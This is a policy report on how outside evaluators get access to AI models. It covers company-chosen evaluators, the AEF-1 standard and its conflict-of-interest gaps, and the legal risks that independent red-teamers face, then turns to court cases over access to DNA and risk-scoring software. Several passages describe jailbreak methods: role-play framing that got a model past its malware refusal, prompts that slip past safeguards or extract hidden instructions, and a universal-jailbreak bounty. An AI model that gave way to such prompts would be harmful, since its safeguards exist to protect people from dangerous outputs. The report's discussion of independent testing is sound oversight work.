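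Anthropic defends some of its secrecy on safety grounds, arguing that malicious actors could use parts of its safety work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, gave a further reason when he defended the redactions to METR's November report. He wrote that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would be commercially harmful and would also give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called them a tradeoff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed his statement in full.

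McCandlish's argument is hard for safety campaigners to dismiss because it starts from their own fear. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast should hesitate to publish instructions that would speed it up. But the same redaction also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and a reader cannot tell which of the two was the reason for a particular cut.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators station inside large banks. A big bank understands its own risks better than any outside observer, so the regulator sends people in to learn about them. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiner or put an unfamiliar one on probation.

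The companies' reasons justify vetting evaluators, limiting what they take away and keeping some findings private, but they don't justify having the company itself do the vetting. A public body could do it, as national regulators do in the EU's scheme for platform data. It could judge an evaluator's security and check whether each redaction in the evidence was necessary. Setting up such a body would take a law, though, and until then a company that refused to choose its own evaluators would probably have none.

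### An attempt to define who qualifies

Evaluators have tried to write the entry conditions themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, published an open letter on 18 September, and more than 200 researchers have since signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) contains five demands:

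- **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
- **Several viewpoints.** A company should embed more than one organisation and let them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access and speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as security and intellectual property.
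- **Protection from retaliation.** Companies should not punish unflattering conclusions, for example by suing, and evaluators need funding that will survive them.
- **Access.** Evaluators should have the access of senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations, except for the data of customers and other third parties.

Faculty appears to fail the first condition. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, Tom's Guide reported. NPR reported that the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict. Apollo's approved list of employees at OpenAI falls well short of the fifth condition. METR's place at Anthropic comes closest to meeting it. But the letter makes no exception for model architecture, so METR's access is still too narrow unless Anthropic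 also withholds the architecture from its own risk assessors.

The letter's signatories cite a more detailed standard, AEF-1, as an example of terms that companies and evaluators could adopt. Under AEF-1, evaluators should at least be able to make open-ended queries of the model, and ideally see its internals. They should also have enough computing power and time, and control the scope, methods and presentation of results. Evaluators fill in and publish a checklist. The public knows from SecureBio's checklist that it got four business days for the Astra test, while the standard describes at least 20 as often necessary.

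In practice, AEF-1 is therefore mainly a disclosure standard. A company that breaks it loses some credibility at most, and only if the evaluator takes the job and reports the shortfall. The company may also replace an evaluator that insists on 20 days with one that accepts four.

### Gaps in the standard and shared funders

The people setting the entry test work in the field that will have to take it. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the forum, is head of governance at Transluce, one of the four organisations OpenAI chose. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued that the whole field is too closely tied to the companies it examines. He wrote that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that pay for evaluation organisations, and that staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. He asked how people would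 react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had grown out of charities with oil money.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found that the employment question in AEF-1 covers only people who work for the evaluator while also working for the AI company or a direct competitor. It misses somebody who left the company last month or has a job offer from it. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist still correctly recorded "No". By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

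AEF-1 also bars the company under review from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar its competitors from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing models at OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the assessment. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

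Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked in nuclear safety, gave NPR a fair answer to the criticism of shared staff. He said evaluators need expertise, and people with expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, says the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. A rule excluding everyone with a past connection could leave almost nobody to do the work.

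METR at least discloses a lot, including that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. The test in its conflict policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thinks the field as a whole fails this test.

His two complaints call for different remedies. The forum could add a couple of questions about recent jobs and pending offers, and Bloomfield's point is not a reason to avoid asking them. Medical guideline panels show how to keep experts who have conflicts. The American heart associations let these panellists join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. Shared funders are a harder problem, because an evaluator that refuses the companies' money needs another source, and much of the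 private money for AI safety comes from people who have also invested in AI.

### Keeping the invitation

An evaluator chosen by a company still has a reason to please it. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products "incentivize a cordial relationship" with them. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted that a related worry had influenced their drafting: developers might stop inviting outsiders.

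This filter is hard to detect because the company doesn't have to refuse a request or threaten anyone. The evaluator chooses a milder phrase, drops a question that would annoy its hosts, or accepts a narrow scope without objecting, and outsiders don't see the version it gave up. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the result depends on which terms evaluators have the dignity to refuse.

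METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its assessments and marks each as a partnership or as having no company involvement. Of 15 entries from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, 12 were partnerships, including every assessment of an OpenAI or Anthropic model. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR could still query their released models, but it would lose access to unreleased ones and to most of its information about how the models behave inside the companies.

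Bak-Coleman doubts that AEF-1 can do anything about a company's power to decide whether an evaluator is invited back. A checklist records an evaluator's present interests, not invitations that may never come. The forum's letter asks for protection from retaliation, but a company that declines to renew an agreement can give another reason. A law that required outside evaluation and set its minimum extent, as Kokotajlo proposes, would help more, especially if someone other than the company appointed the evaluator.

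The evidence does not show that evaluators have given in to the companies. METR published an unwelcome finding about Anthropic's warning threshold three weeks after announcing its place there, and Apollo's Alex Meinke complained publicly about OpenAI's terms soon after agreeing to them. Both evaluators are well known, so either company would have attracted attention by dropping them. A new firm in Anthropic's first tier lacks that protection and needs the company's approval to publish anything.

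### Evaluators who never get an invitation

Standards for evaluators do little for people who have no access. Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes that the evaluator already has enough access to make an assessment. Their own framework, PAAI, covers, in order, who has power over the tests and resources, on what terms others get access to them, whether the tests and resources are adequate for the purpose, and how independently the evaluator can choose targets, publish and continue its work.

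A study of twelve African projects found three patterns. In "extractive collaboration", Africans contribute data, labour or test questions to work that others control. In "dependent innovation", they lead the design but rely on someone else's computers, money or models, as with the language benchmark AfroBench. In "constrained independence", they lead the design and control at least some of the resources, but cannot expand the work or sustain it for long, as with Lelapa AI. The study covers only documented projects and does not show that any laboratory turned an African evaluator away. It suggests why so few would get far enough to ask for access, and a count of refusals would miss those who never asked.

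Adan and colleagues treat free credits from a provider as giving the recipient only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. By that measure METR, which is funded by donations but accepts free access and computing from AI companies, is not fully independent either. METR differs in having donors and a reputation to fall back on.

Money limits the field in richer countries too. Anthropic is paying Accenture, but it has been discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. A university group or a small charity would need to pay staff who can leave their other work for months, so a programme open to nonprofits may admit only those with large donors. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also evaluate AI systems. None of the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have named comes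 from a university or a government.

Companies can deny governments access too. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing, which raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models. The institute had tested Anthropic's models before, has expert staff and does not sell a competing product, so it would probably meet any sensible standard for a qualified evaluator.

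Semafor did not report Anthropic's reason. The company may have had a good one, since American export controls had forced it to suspend two models worldwide three months earlier. On the day of the report, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to the nonprofit that had examined OpenAI's incidents. The institute had nobody to appeal to and could only ask Anthropic again.

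## Testing AI systems without the company's permission

An uninvited outsider can still test a released model through an ordinary account, for example by asking a chatbot legal questions to see whether it gives women worse advice than men. Research into more dangerous failures is riskier for the tester, who usually has to get the model to break its own rules, and developers' terms of service often forbid that. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney among the companies whose terms often ruled out such research. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

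### What the tester risks

The most likely penalty is a closed account, which is also the easiest for a company to impose. Longpre and colleagues found that companies often explain little about how they enforce their terms and offer researchers no formal way to justify their work or appeal. The researcher may also lose other projects that depend on the same account. The company does not have to prove that the testing did harm, and the researcher may have nobody to give evidence to that it was harmless.

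A company can also sue for breach of contract, since users accept its terms when they open an account. To win substantial damages, it would normally have to show that the breach caused it a loss, which is hard when the tester paid for the queries.

Testers who work without a company's permission risk criminal penalties as well as civil claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which forbids access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a system do not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. That helps a tester whose account is still open, but it is less clear whether it helps one who returns under a new name after a ban. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but the policy doesn't stop a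 company from suing, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research.

The last risk comes from copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, which can include software. A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act. A study of a chatbot may involve thousands of prompts, so the damages could be very large if a court decided that each prompt bypassed a lock.

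### Telling testers from attackers

Companies have a good reason for these bans. They can see a user's messages and account details but not the user's motive, and a researcher testing whether a model will help write malware sends much the same messages as a criminal who wants the malware. One study of chatbots describes a model that refused a question about malware and then answered it when the user hid the question inside a role-playing game.

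Longpre and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell researchers from attackers, but argue that the bans mostly discourage researchers, since attackers look for weaknesses anyway. This is partly right. A criminal who loses an account can open another under a false name, while an academic who publishes under her own name is easy to find and may need the account for years. But a company can't exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher, because attackers would claim it too. Somebody has to check these claims, and for now that is usually the company.

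### Asking the company first

Several developers run programmes that give outside researchers a form of qualified access. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in credits for using its models, and Anthropic has a similar programme for research on AI safety. Applicants describe themselves and their project, and the company decides whom to accept. The credits pay for queries but do not by themselves permit a researcher to break the terms of service.

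Applicants to the EU's vetted researcher scheme must meet more conditions, but a public authority judges them and must give written reasons for a refusal, which companies do not have to do. Longpre and colleagues described some of the companies' access programmes as unresponsive. Researchers who got no reply had to wait or go ahead without permission and risk losing their accounts.

Some programmes invite attacks on a model's safeguards. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that could get its ChatGPT agent to answer all ten questions in a test of its biological and chemical safeguards. Applicants had to give their affiliation and experience. OpenAI chose testers from among the applicants, and a confidentiality agreement covered the testers' prompts and findings. Under those terms, a tester who thought OpenAI had fixed the problem badly could not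 publish the evidence. The secrecy is understandable, because a working prompt could help someone make a weapon.

Bug bounties, which pay people who report security flaws, often include a promise not to sue. In 2024 these promises mostly covered traditional problems, such as breaking into someone else's account, and left out research on bias or harmful answers. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, according to an account published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Such a promise gives little protection to a tester who has embarrassed the company, because the company can decide afterwards that it never applied.

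### The safe harbour letter

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues released an open letter, signed by hundreds of researchers and advocates, that asked AI companies to adopt two voluntary safe harbours, which would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and from having their accounts closed.

The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue over good-faith research in the public interest. It would cover every kind of flaw, including all outputs that a company's terms forbid. Researchers would have to obey the law and follow the company's policy on disclosing vulnerabilities, which typically means reporting a flaw privately before publishing it.

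This commitment would let researchers test without advance permission, but they would still bear the burden of justification later. If a dispute arose, they would have to show that they had kept to the conditions, and a court could decide whether they had. This would suit honest researchers, who can keep records of what they did. It would also address some of the companies' concerns, since an attacker could not meet the conditions.

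The technical safe harbour is a promise not to close researchers' accounts or otherwise block their work. It is harder to provide because a company's automatic systems act on suspicious messages before a judge could look at them. The letter's second demand was therefore fairer access, with independent reviewers instead of companies judging researchers' requests. Longpre and colleagues suggested larger researcher programmes with impartial review of applications. Reviewers could approve projects in advance, or at least examine suspensions that researchers considered unfair.

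Independent review would make the company's decision more like a regulator's. The proposal gives little detail about who the reviewers would be, who would pay them, or what would happen if a company ignored their decision. Reviewers would also need to see enough of a project to recognize an attacker who has a plausible story.

Before the letter came out, OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere, a Canadian developer, already permitted stress tests and adversarial attacks on its models, though without an explicit legal promise.

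### The petition for a copyright exemption

Testers also tried to change the law. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the ban in Section 1201, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. Anyone who wants a new exemption must prove that the ban hinders lawful uses of copyrighted works, or probably will within three years. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes how the first request for an exemption for AI safety research, Proposed Class 4, failed.

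Jonathan Weiss filed the petition, which asked for permission to bypass protections on generative AI models to study bias. The Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research, and HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, wanted the permission to also cover research on other harmful outputs, such as sexual images and copyright infringement. Longpre and other academics supported the wider version and called it "trustworthiness" research. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner each wrote to the Office to stress the value of such work.

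The opponents were a trade association for app developers, the organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of entertainment companies. They argued that an exemption for any computer running AI could cover DVD players and televisions, and that Congress should decide the matter while the technology was new. Their most effective argument was that researchers' contracts with AI companies stopped them, and that the Copyright Office had no power to change those contracts.

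The Register thought the researchers' work was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But she recommended refusing their request because they had not shown that Section 1201, which bans breaking digital locks, was holding them back. They had to prove that they could lawfully do the research if the ban did not exist. In her view, companies could close their accounts even without the ban.

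She also doubted that the researchers were breaking any locks in the legal sense. They had named three kinds of barrier:

| Barrier | How researchers get round it | Why the Register thought the ban did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Open a new account after a ban, or use a colleague's | Using valid login details does not bypass a lock, even if the terms forbid it |
| Limits on the number of queries | Add automatic pauses, or switch internet addresses | Pausing respects the limit, and the limit does not control access to a copyrighted work |
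| Safeguards against harmful answers | Write "jailbreak" prompts that slip past them, or retrain the model | Users need no key or special process to get in, and the system handles these prompts like any others |

Most district courts that had considered the question of borrowed or misused passwords agreed with her first conclusion. She based the others on a record she called thin.

### The evidence of deterrence

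The petition's supporters documented two cases of companies closing testers' accounts. In one, the artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator could produce pictures very close to copyrighted ones. Midjourney banned him after he first reported his results. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, but the company closed those too and kept his subscription fees. It also changed its terms to threaten legal action against users who tried to violate intellectual property rights.

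The other case is *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreak prompts. It left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main experiment and could run only a small test of it, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. The study also tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and did not report any trouble with those.

The Register agreed that account controls had got in the way of research in both cases. But nobody had threatened Southen with a claim under Section 1201, and the *Masterkey* researchers did not say they would have got round Baidu's controls if the law had allowed it. Supporters also said that fear of the law put researchers off, but the Register noted that they gave no specific example of a project dropped because of Section 1201.

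The Register said that the petitioners did not strictly need to produce a threatening letter or a lawsuit. Even so, it is hard to see what evidence would have satisfied her, because researchers who abandon an idea out of caution seldom write it down, and those who go ahead show that the law did not stop them. Wrongful exclusions are hard to count for the same reason. The difficulty of proof probably did not change the result here, because the Register had a separate reason to think that the law did not apply.

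The academics cited a finding that independent testing had concentrated on Meta's downloadable models, which researchers can run on their own machines without an account that Meta could close. The Register used the finding to show that an exemption need not cover such models. The finding deserved more attention because it is also some of the better evidence that account controls influence which companies outsiders examine. If researchers prefer models they can't lose access to, developers of closed models face less criticism than they should.

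NTIA, the telecommunications agency, agreed that new accounts and query limits fell outside the ban but still supported an exemption. It thought a prompt that tricks a model into revealing its hidden instructions would bypass a lock. It also pointed out that a researcher willing to accept the modest penalty for breaking a contract might still fear the heavier one under Section 1201. The Register disagreed about the prompts and declined to read the existing exemption for security research as covering biased or discriminatory outputs.

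She also had doubts about letting people bypass controls on a company's own servers. Earlier exemptions covered devices and copies that people had lawfully obtained, such as a phone or a DVD. Running a large model costs money, and she worried that heavy unauthorised use could make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services. This is a fair objection to testers who evade payment or query limits, but it has little force against someone who pays for every query, even if the queries are awkward.

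The Librarian adopted the Register's recommendations in October 2024. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed her reasoning because it treated common research methods as lawful under Section 1201. Casey Ellis, founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, went further in an interview with Alger (2024), saying that researchers could now use these methods "without fear of reprisal" under that law. That is too confident, because the Register wrote that she was not approving the conduct, only placing it outside her authority, and a court could agree with NTIA instead. Her reasoning also doesn't protect researchers from contract claims or closed accounts, which she had identified as the real obstacles.

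### The round now under way

The Register had encouraged researchers to try again if they could show that Section 1201 was harming their work. Petitions for the next round closed on 24 August 2026, and any new exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

The procedure favours people who already have an exemption, because they can ask for a simple renewal, which the U.S. Copyright Office normally grants unless opponents bring serious evidence against it. The Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that it received 43 renewal petitions and intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Manufacturers had submitted sworn statements that cast doubt on the earlier evidence for that exemption, so the repairers must make their full case again. AI testers have no exemption to renew, so they would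 also have to make a full case.

The Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions, together with the medical device renewal, into ten classes. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, mentions classes on captions, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, but none on AI research. His list is incomplete, and the Office's summary of the round names only the repair class, so it is unclear from these sources whether anyone has asked again for an AI testing exemption. If someone has, supporters must submit their legal arguments and evidence by 7 December 2026, and opponents have until 22 February 2027 to reply. Otherwise, the next exemption anyone could request would start in October 2030.

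The Office does intend to renew the exemption for security research. That exemption generally requires the tester to have lawfully acquired the device or to have the system owner's permission, so it is of little use to someone testing a chatbot on a company's servers without permission. Gayed also quotes the Office as accepting that another exemption lets nonprofit academic researchers break locks to compile training data for AI models.

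### Promises since 2024

The most useful change for testers came from the EU. Companies that sign the 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. This covers both protections the 2024 letter asked for. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data or endanger the public, and they must follow a policy for disclosing flaws responsibly. That policy normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

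OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused. The AI Office can examine whether signatories keep their commitments, so this promise is harder to withdraw quietly than one in a company's own policy. But it appears in the section on evaluators who get access from companies under criteria the companies write. Someone who tests a model through an ordinary account, without applying, may not be able to rely on it.

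*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a shared system for reporting flaws. Testers would fill in a standard report, companies would accept reports on a wide range of problems and protect those who sent them, and a central body would pass each report to everyone it affected. The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed.

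A standard report could also help researchers justify their testing. If a company later accuses a researcher of an attack, her record of which model she tested, what she did and when she told the company is good evidence of her intentions. The proposal still depends on companies agreeing to take part.

In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to sue over it. This is more dependable than a policy that lets the company alone decide what counts as good faith, but a developer that dislikes outside testing doesn't have to adopt it.

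### Who has been punished

Most documented punishments of people who tested AI models have been account closures, like those of Southen and the *Masterkey* researchers. Companies have also issued warnings. In September 2024, OpenAI emailed users who had tried to make its new o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning and threatened to cut off their access to the model. At least one of them worked on AI security for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. OpenAI had a commercial reason to hide the reasoning, since competitors could train their own models on it, but outsiders also needed to see it to check how the model reached its answers.

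The record for the 2024 petition contains no case of an AI company suing a researcher for testing its model. Longpre and colleagues gave the example of OpenAI's response to a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times*, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had in effect hacked ChatGPT to obtain copies of its articles. This shows how readily a company may describe unwelcome testing as an attack, but OpenAI was defending itself against a rich opponent, not suing a researcher.

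Social media companies provide clearer precedents. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data shared by volunteers, saying it was protecting users' privacy. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported on hate speech on the platform. X alleged breach of contract and violations of the anti-hacking law, claims an AI tester might also face, and blamed the group for the loss of tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, but the group still had to pay for its defence, and X appealed.

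Fear of retaliation is more widespread than documented cases of it. The Hacking Policy Council told the Copyright Office that researchers worried about suspension and legal action, and Ellis told Alger that companies had often used Section 1201 to retaliate against security researchers. Neither said how many projects people had dropped. Many researchers in the Irish regulator's survey also feared repercussions, but for research on large platforms, not for testing chatbots. A researcher may take the risk seriously without having seen an AI company sue a colleague, especially if her university would not pay for a lawyer. But the evidence supports a narrower claim than campaigners sometimes make. Companies close accounts, but lawsuits over testing AI models have so far mostly not materialized.

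Critics who never tested a model have faced a different kind of pressure. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which had campaigned for California's AI safety law, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. OpenAI demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. It also subpoenaed other nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its litigation with Elon Musk, which Encode had supported with a brief, and said it wanted to know who was funding its critics. It may fairly ask whether Musk is, but messages with legislators about a bill seem to have little to do with that question. In an American civil case, a lawyer can issue a subpoena without first persuading a judge that the documents are necessary, and the recipient must hand them over or go to the trouble of objecting.

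## Defendants and claimants who ask a court for the evidence

A murder defendant does not have to prove that he has a right to be heard in court. A job applicant who sues over her own rejection usually doesn't either, unlike the many safety groups that American courts turn away for lack of standing. But the defendant and the applicant may still have to justify seeing how the software that counted against them works. Their requests must be specific, and the details they need are often in the material they are asking to see.

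A defendant needs to know enough about a program to say what to look for in it, but showing that knowledge may make access seem unnecessary. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), one of the cases behind Cen and colleagues' idea of the "privatization of proof", a defendant in California asked for the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program. The appeal court held that the defence had undercut its claim to need the code by showing that it understood the program's method from patents and published articles.

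### The code behind a DNA match

Six years later, a court in New Jersey ruled the opposite way on the same program. In April 2017 two gunmen fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Ordinary DNA analysis linked him to parts of the mask, but the samples from the guns were unsuitable for that method. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, and the program identified Pickett as a source of the DNA on the revolver.

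TrueAllele calculates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the sample fits the suspect than an unrelated person. In New Jersey criminal cases, a judge must decide whether a novel scientific method is generally accepted in its field before a jury hears about it. At the hearing on TrueAllele, Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for the prosecution for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code and the records of its development.

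The trial judge refused in June 2020. He gave weight to studies that had tested the program and to courts elsewhere that had accepted it. He also noted that the prosecution would let a defence expert view the code at its office and take notes.

The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) reversed that decision. Under its reasoning, whoever wants to keep the code secret must first show that it is a trade secret, which the court accepted here. The burden then moves to the defendant, who must show a "particularized need" for the code. The judge considers four factors:

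| Factor | What the defendant must show | What Pickett offered |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | A reason to think the code matters, with expert support | A 24-page expert declaration and evidence of errors in two similar programs |
| Specificity | Exactly what he wants | A list including the code for the version used, bug reports and test data |
| Safeguards | That a court can protect the company's secret | A draft protective order, and one from an Illinois case about a rival program |
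| Anything special to the case | Why this technology needs closer inspection | No true value exists against which to check a likelihood ratio |

A laboratory can check a breathalyser against a blood test, but there is no such check on a likelihood ratio. The court thought examining the code was the closest substitute.

The prosecution relied on 36 validation studies of TrueAllele, but only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin had written six of those and advised on the other. Eighteen courts had refused independent access to TrueAllele's code. The judges gave that number little weight because none of those courts had considered whether the code correctly carried out the published method, and several had relied on a 2012 ruling from Pennsylvania.

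A better argument for the prosecution was that testing can find errors without anybody reading the code. Errors in STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, had first come to light through testing. The court acknowledged this but pointed to FST, a program that had passed several validation studies and that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of cases. When outsiders read FST's code, they found that it left some DNA locations out of the calculation without telling the user and tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

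Pickett got out of the circle by using what others had learned about other programs. His expert, Nathaniel Adams, had reviewed the code of both STRmix and FST. Cen and colleagues note that the defect in FST was not apparent from its documentation. A defendant without such examples is in a much weaker position. In *State v. Ghigliotty* (2020), the same appeal court had set aside an order to produce the algorithms of a new ballistics scanner because nothing concrete on the record showed why the defence needed them. The first person to challenge a new kind of AI system is likely to be in Ghigliotty's position.

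### Terms of a protective order

A protective order lets one side in a lawsuit see confidential material under conditions the court enforces. By the time of the appeal, the argument in Pickett's case was mostly about these conditions.

Cybergenetics had offered to let an expert inspect the code on its own terms. The expert could take notes only by hand, under supervision, and would automatically owe $1 million for a breach. The prosecution later dropped several conditions, such as substantial inspection fees, but kept the automatic penalty, even for negligent breaches, and wanted the defence to carry $3 million in insurance. Adams doubted that any expert would accept such liability.

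Perlin had argued that reading the code was unreasonable because a person would need about eight and a half years to read its 170,000 lines. The judges used his estimate against the prosecution, concluding from it that looking at the code and copying parts by hand was not a real inspection.

The defence proposed that the expert work on a separate computer, run the software needed for the review and copy short extracts for a report. The proposal barred anyone with a commercial interest in competing software from seeing the material, and made deliberate breaches subject to civil and criminal sanctions. The appeal court called these protections reasonable and left the final wording to the trial judge. It noted that a federal court in northern California, which hears some of the world's most valuable patent cases, has a model order that lets experts print parts of the code and sets no automatic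 financial penalty.

A protective order keeps a trade secret from competitors, which is the reason the law protects trade secrets, and a defendant does not compete with the makers of DNA software. But other challengers learn little from code disclosed under such an order. Under the defence's own draft, the expert could use the code only in Pickett's case, and the parties would file it under seal. The public knows about FST's defect because a federal judge unsealed the code at the request of the news organisation ProPublica. If FST's code had stayed under an order like Pickett's, he would have had less evidence for his own request.

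### A risk score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending on a scale of one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its measures. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, although the report included a warning that they should not be used to decide whether someone goes to prison. He sentenced Loomis to six years in custody, followed by five under supervision.

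Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treats its method as a trade secret and does not reveal how it weighs the factors behind a score. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that he could not check the accuracy of a score without knowing how COMPAS had reached it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court refused without dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

The court reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. He could check the 21 listed questions and answers about his criminal history, and he could use other facts to argue that the scores were wrong. That let him correct a mistaken number of arrests, but not find out whether the program gave arrests too much weight. The court also accepted the sentencing judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

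The justices had doubts about the program. Wisconsin had not yet tested it on its own population, and ProPublica had found that it wrongly rated black defendants in Florida as high risk more often than white ones, though Northpointe disputed that analysis. The court therefore ruled that COMPAS scores could never be the deciding factor, and that every sentencing report containing them must warn the judge about these problems and the secrecy of the method. But a judge cannot work out from such a warning whether a particular score is too high or too low. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

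The two defendants were at different stages of a criminal case, which explains much of the difference. In New Jersey the prosecution had to show that its new scientific evidence was reliable before a jury could hear it, so doubts about the code counted against the prosecution. Loomis was contesting a sentence already imposed, and the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. In Wisconsin, a defendant who says that a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, so secrecy counted against Loomis.

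### Bias tests under a lawyer's direction

A protective order may not help if the company has stronger grounds than trade secrecy for withholding evidence. Workday sells software that helps employers screen job applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, plaintiffs allege that its AI tools are more likely to reject people who are African American, disabled or over 40. They asked for the data from Workday's own bias tests, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request on 29 May 2026.

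Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that Beeler found the data covered by attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers had selected it for the purpose of legal advice and the company had not submitted it to a regulator. The judge also held that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Unlike trade secrecy, this privilege is not normally overridden when the other side shows that it needs the material.

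The plaintiffs also wanted data on people who had applied for jobs with Workday's customers, to look for bias themselves. Customers own that data under their contracts with Workday, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). Beeler held that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it. But some customers the plaintiffs had subpoenaed had told them to ask Workday. She encouraged the parties to work this out together.

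Lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright read the outcome as less severe, according to a PYMNTS summary, because Workday did have to hand over the historical data underlying its bias audits. If so, the plaintiffs may be able to run some tests of their own, though without seeing Workday's findings.

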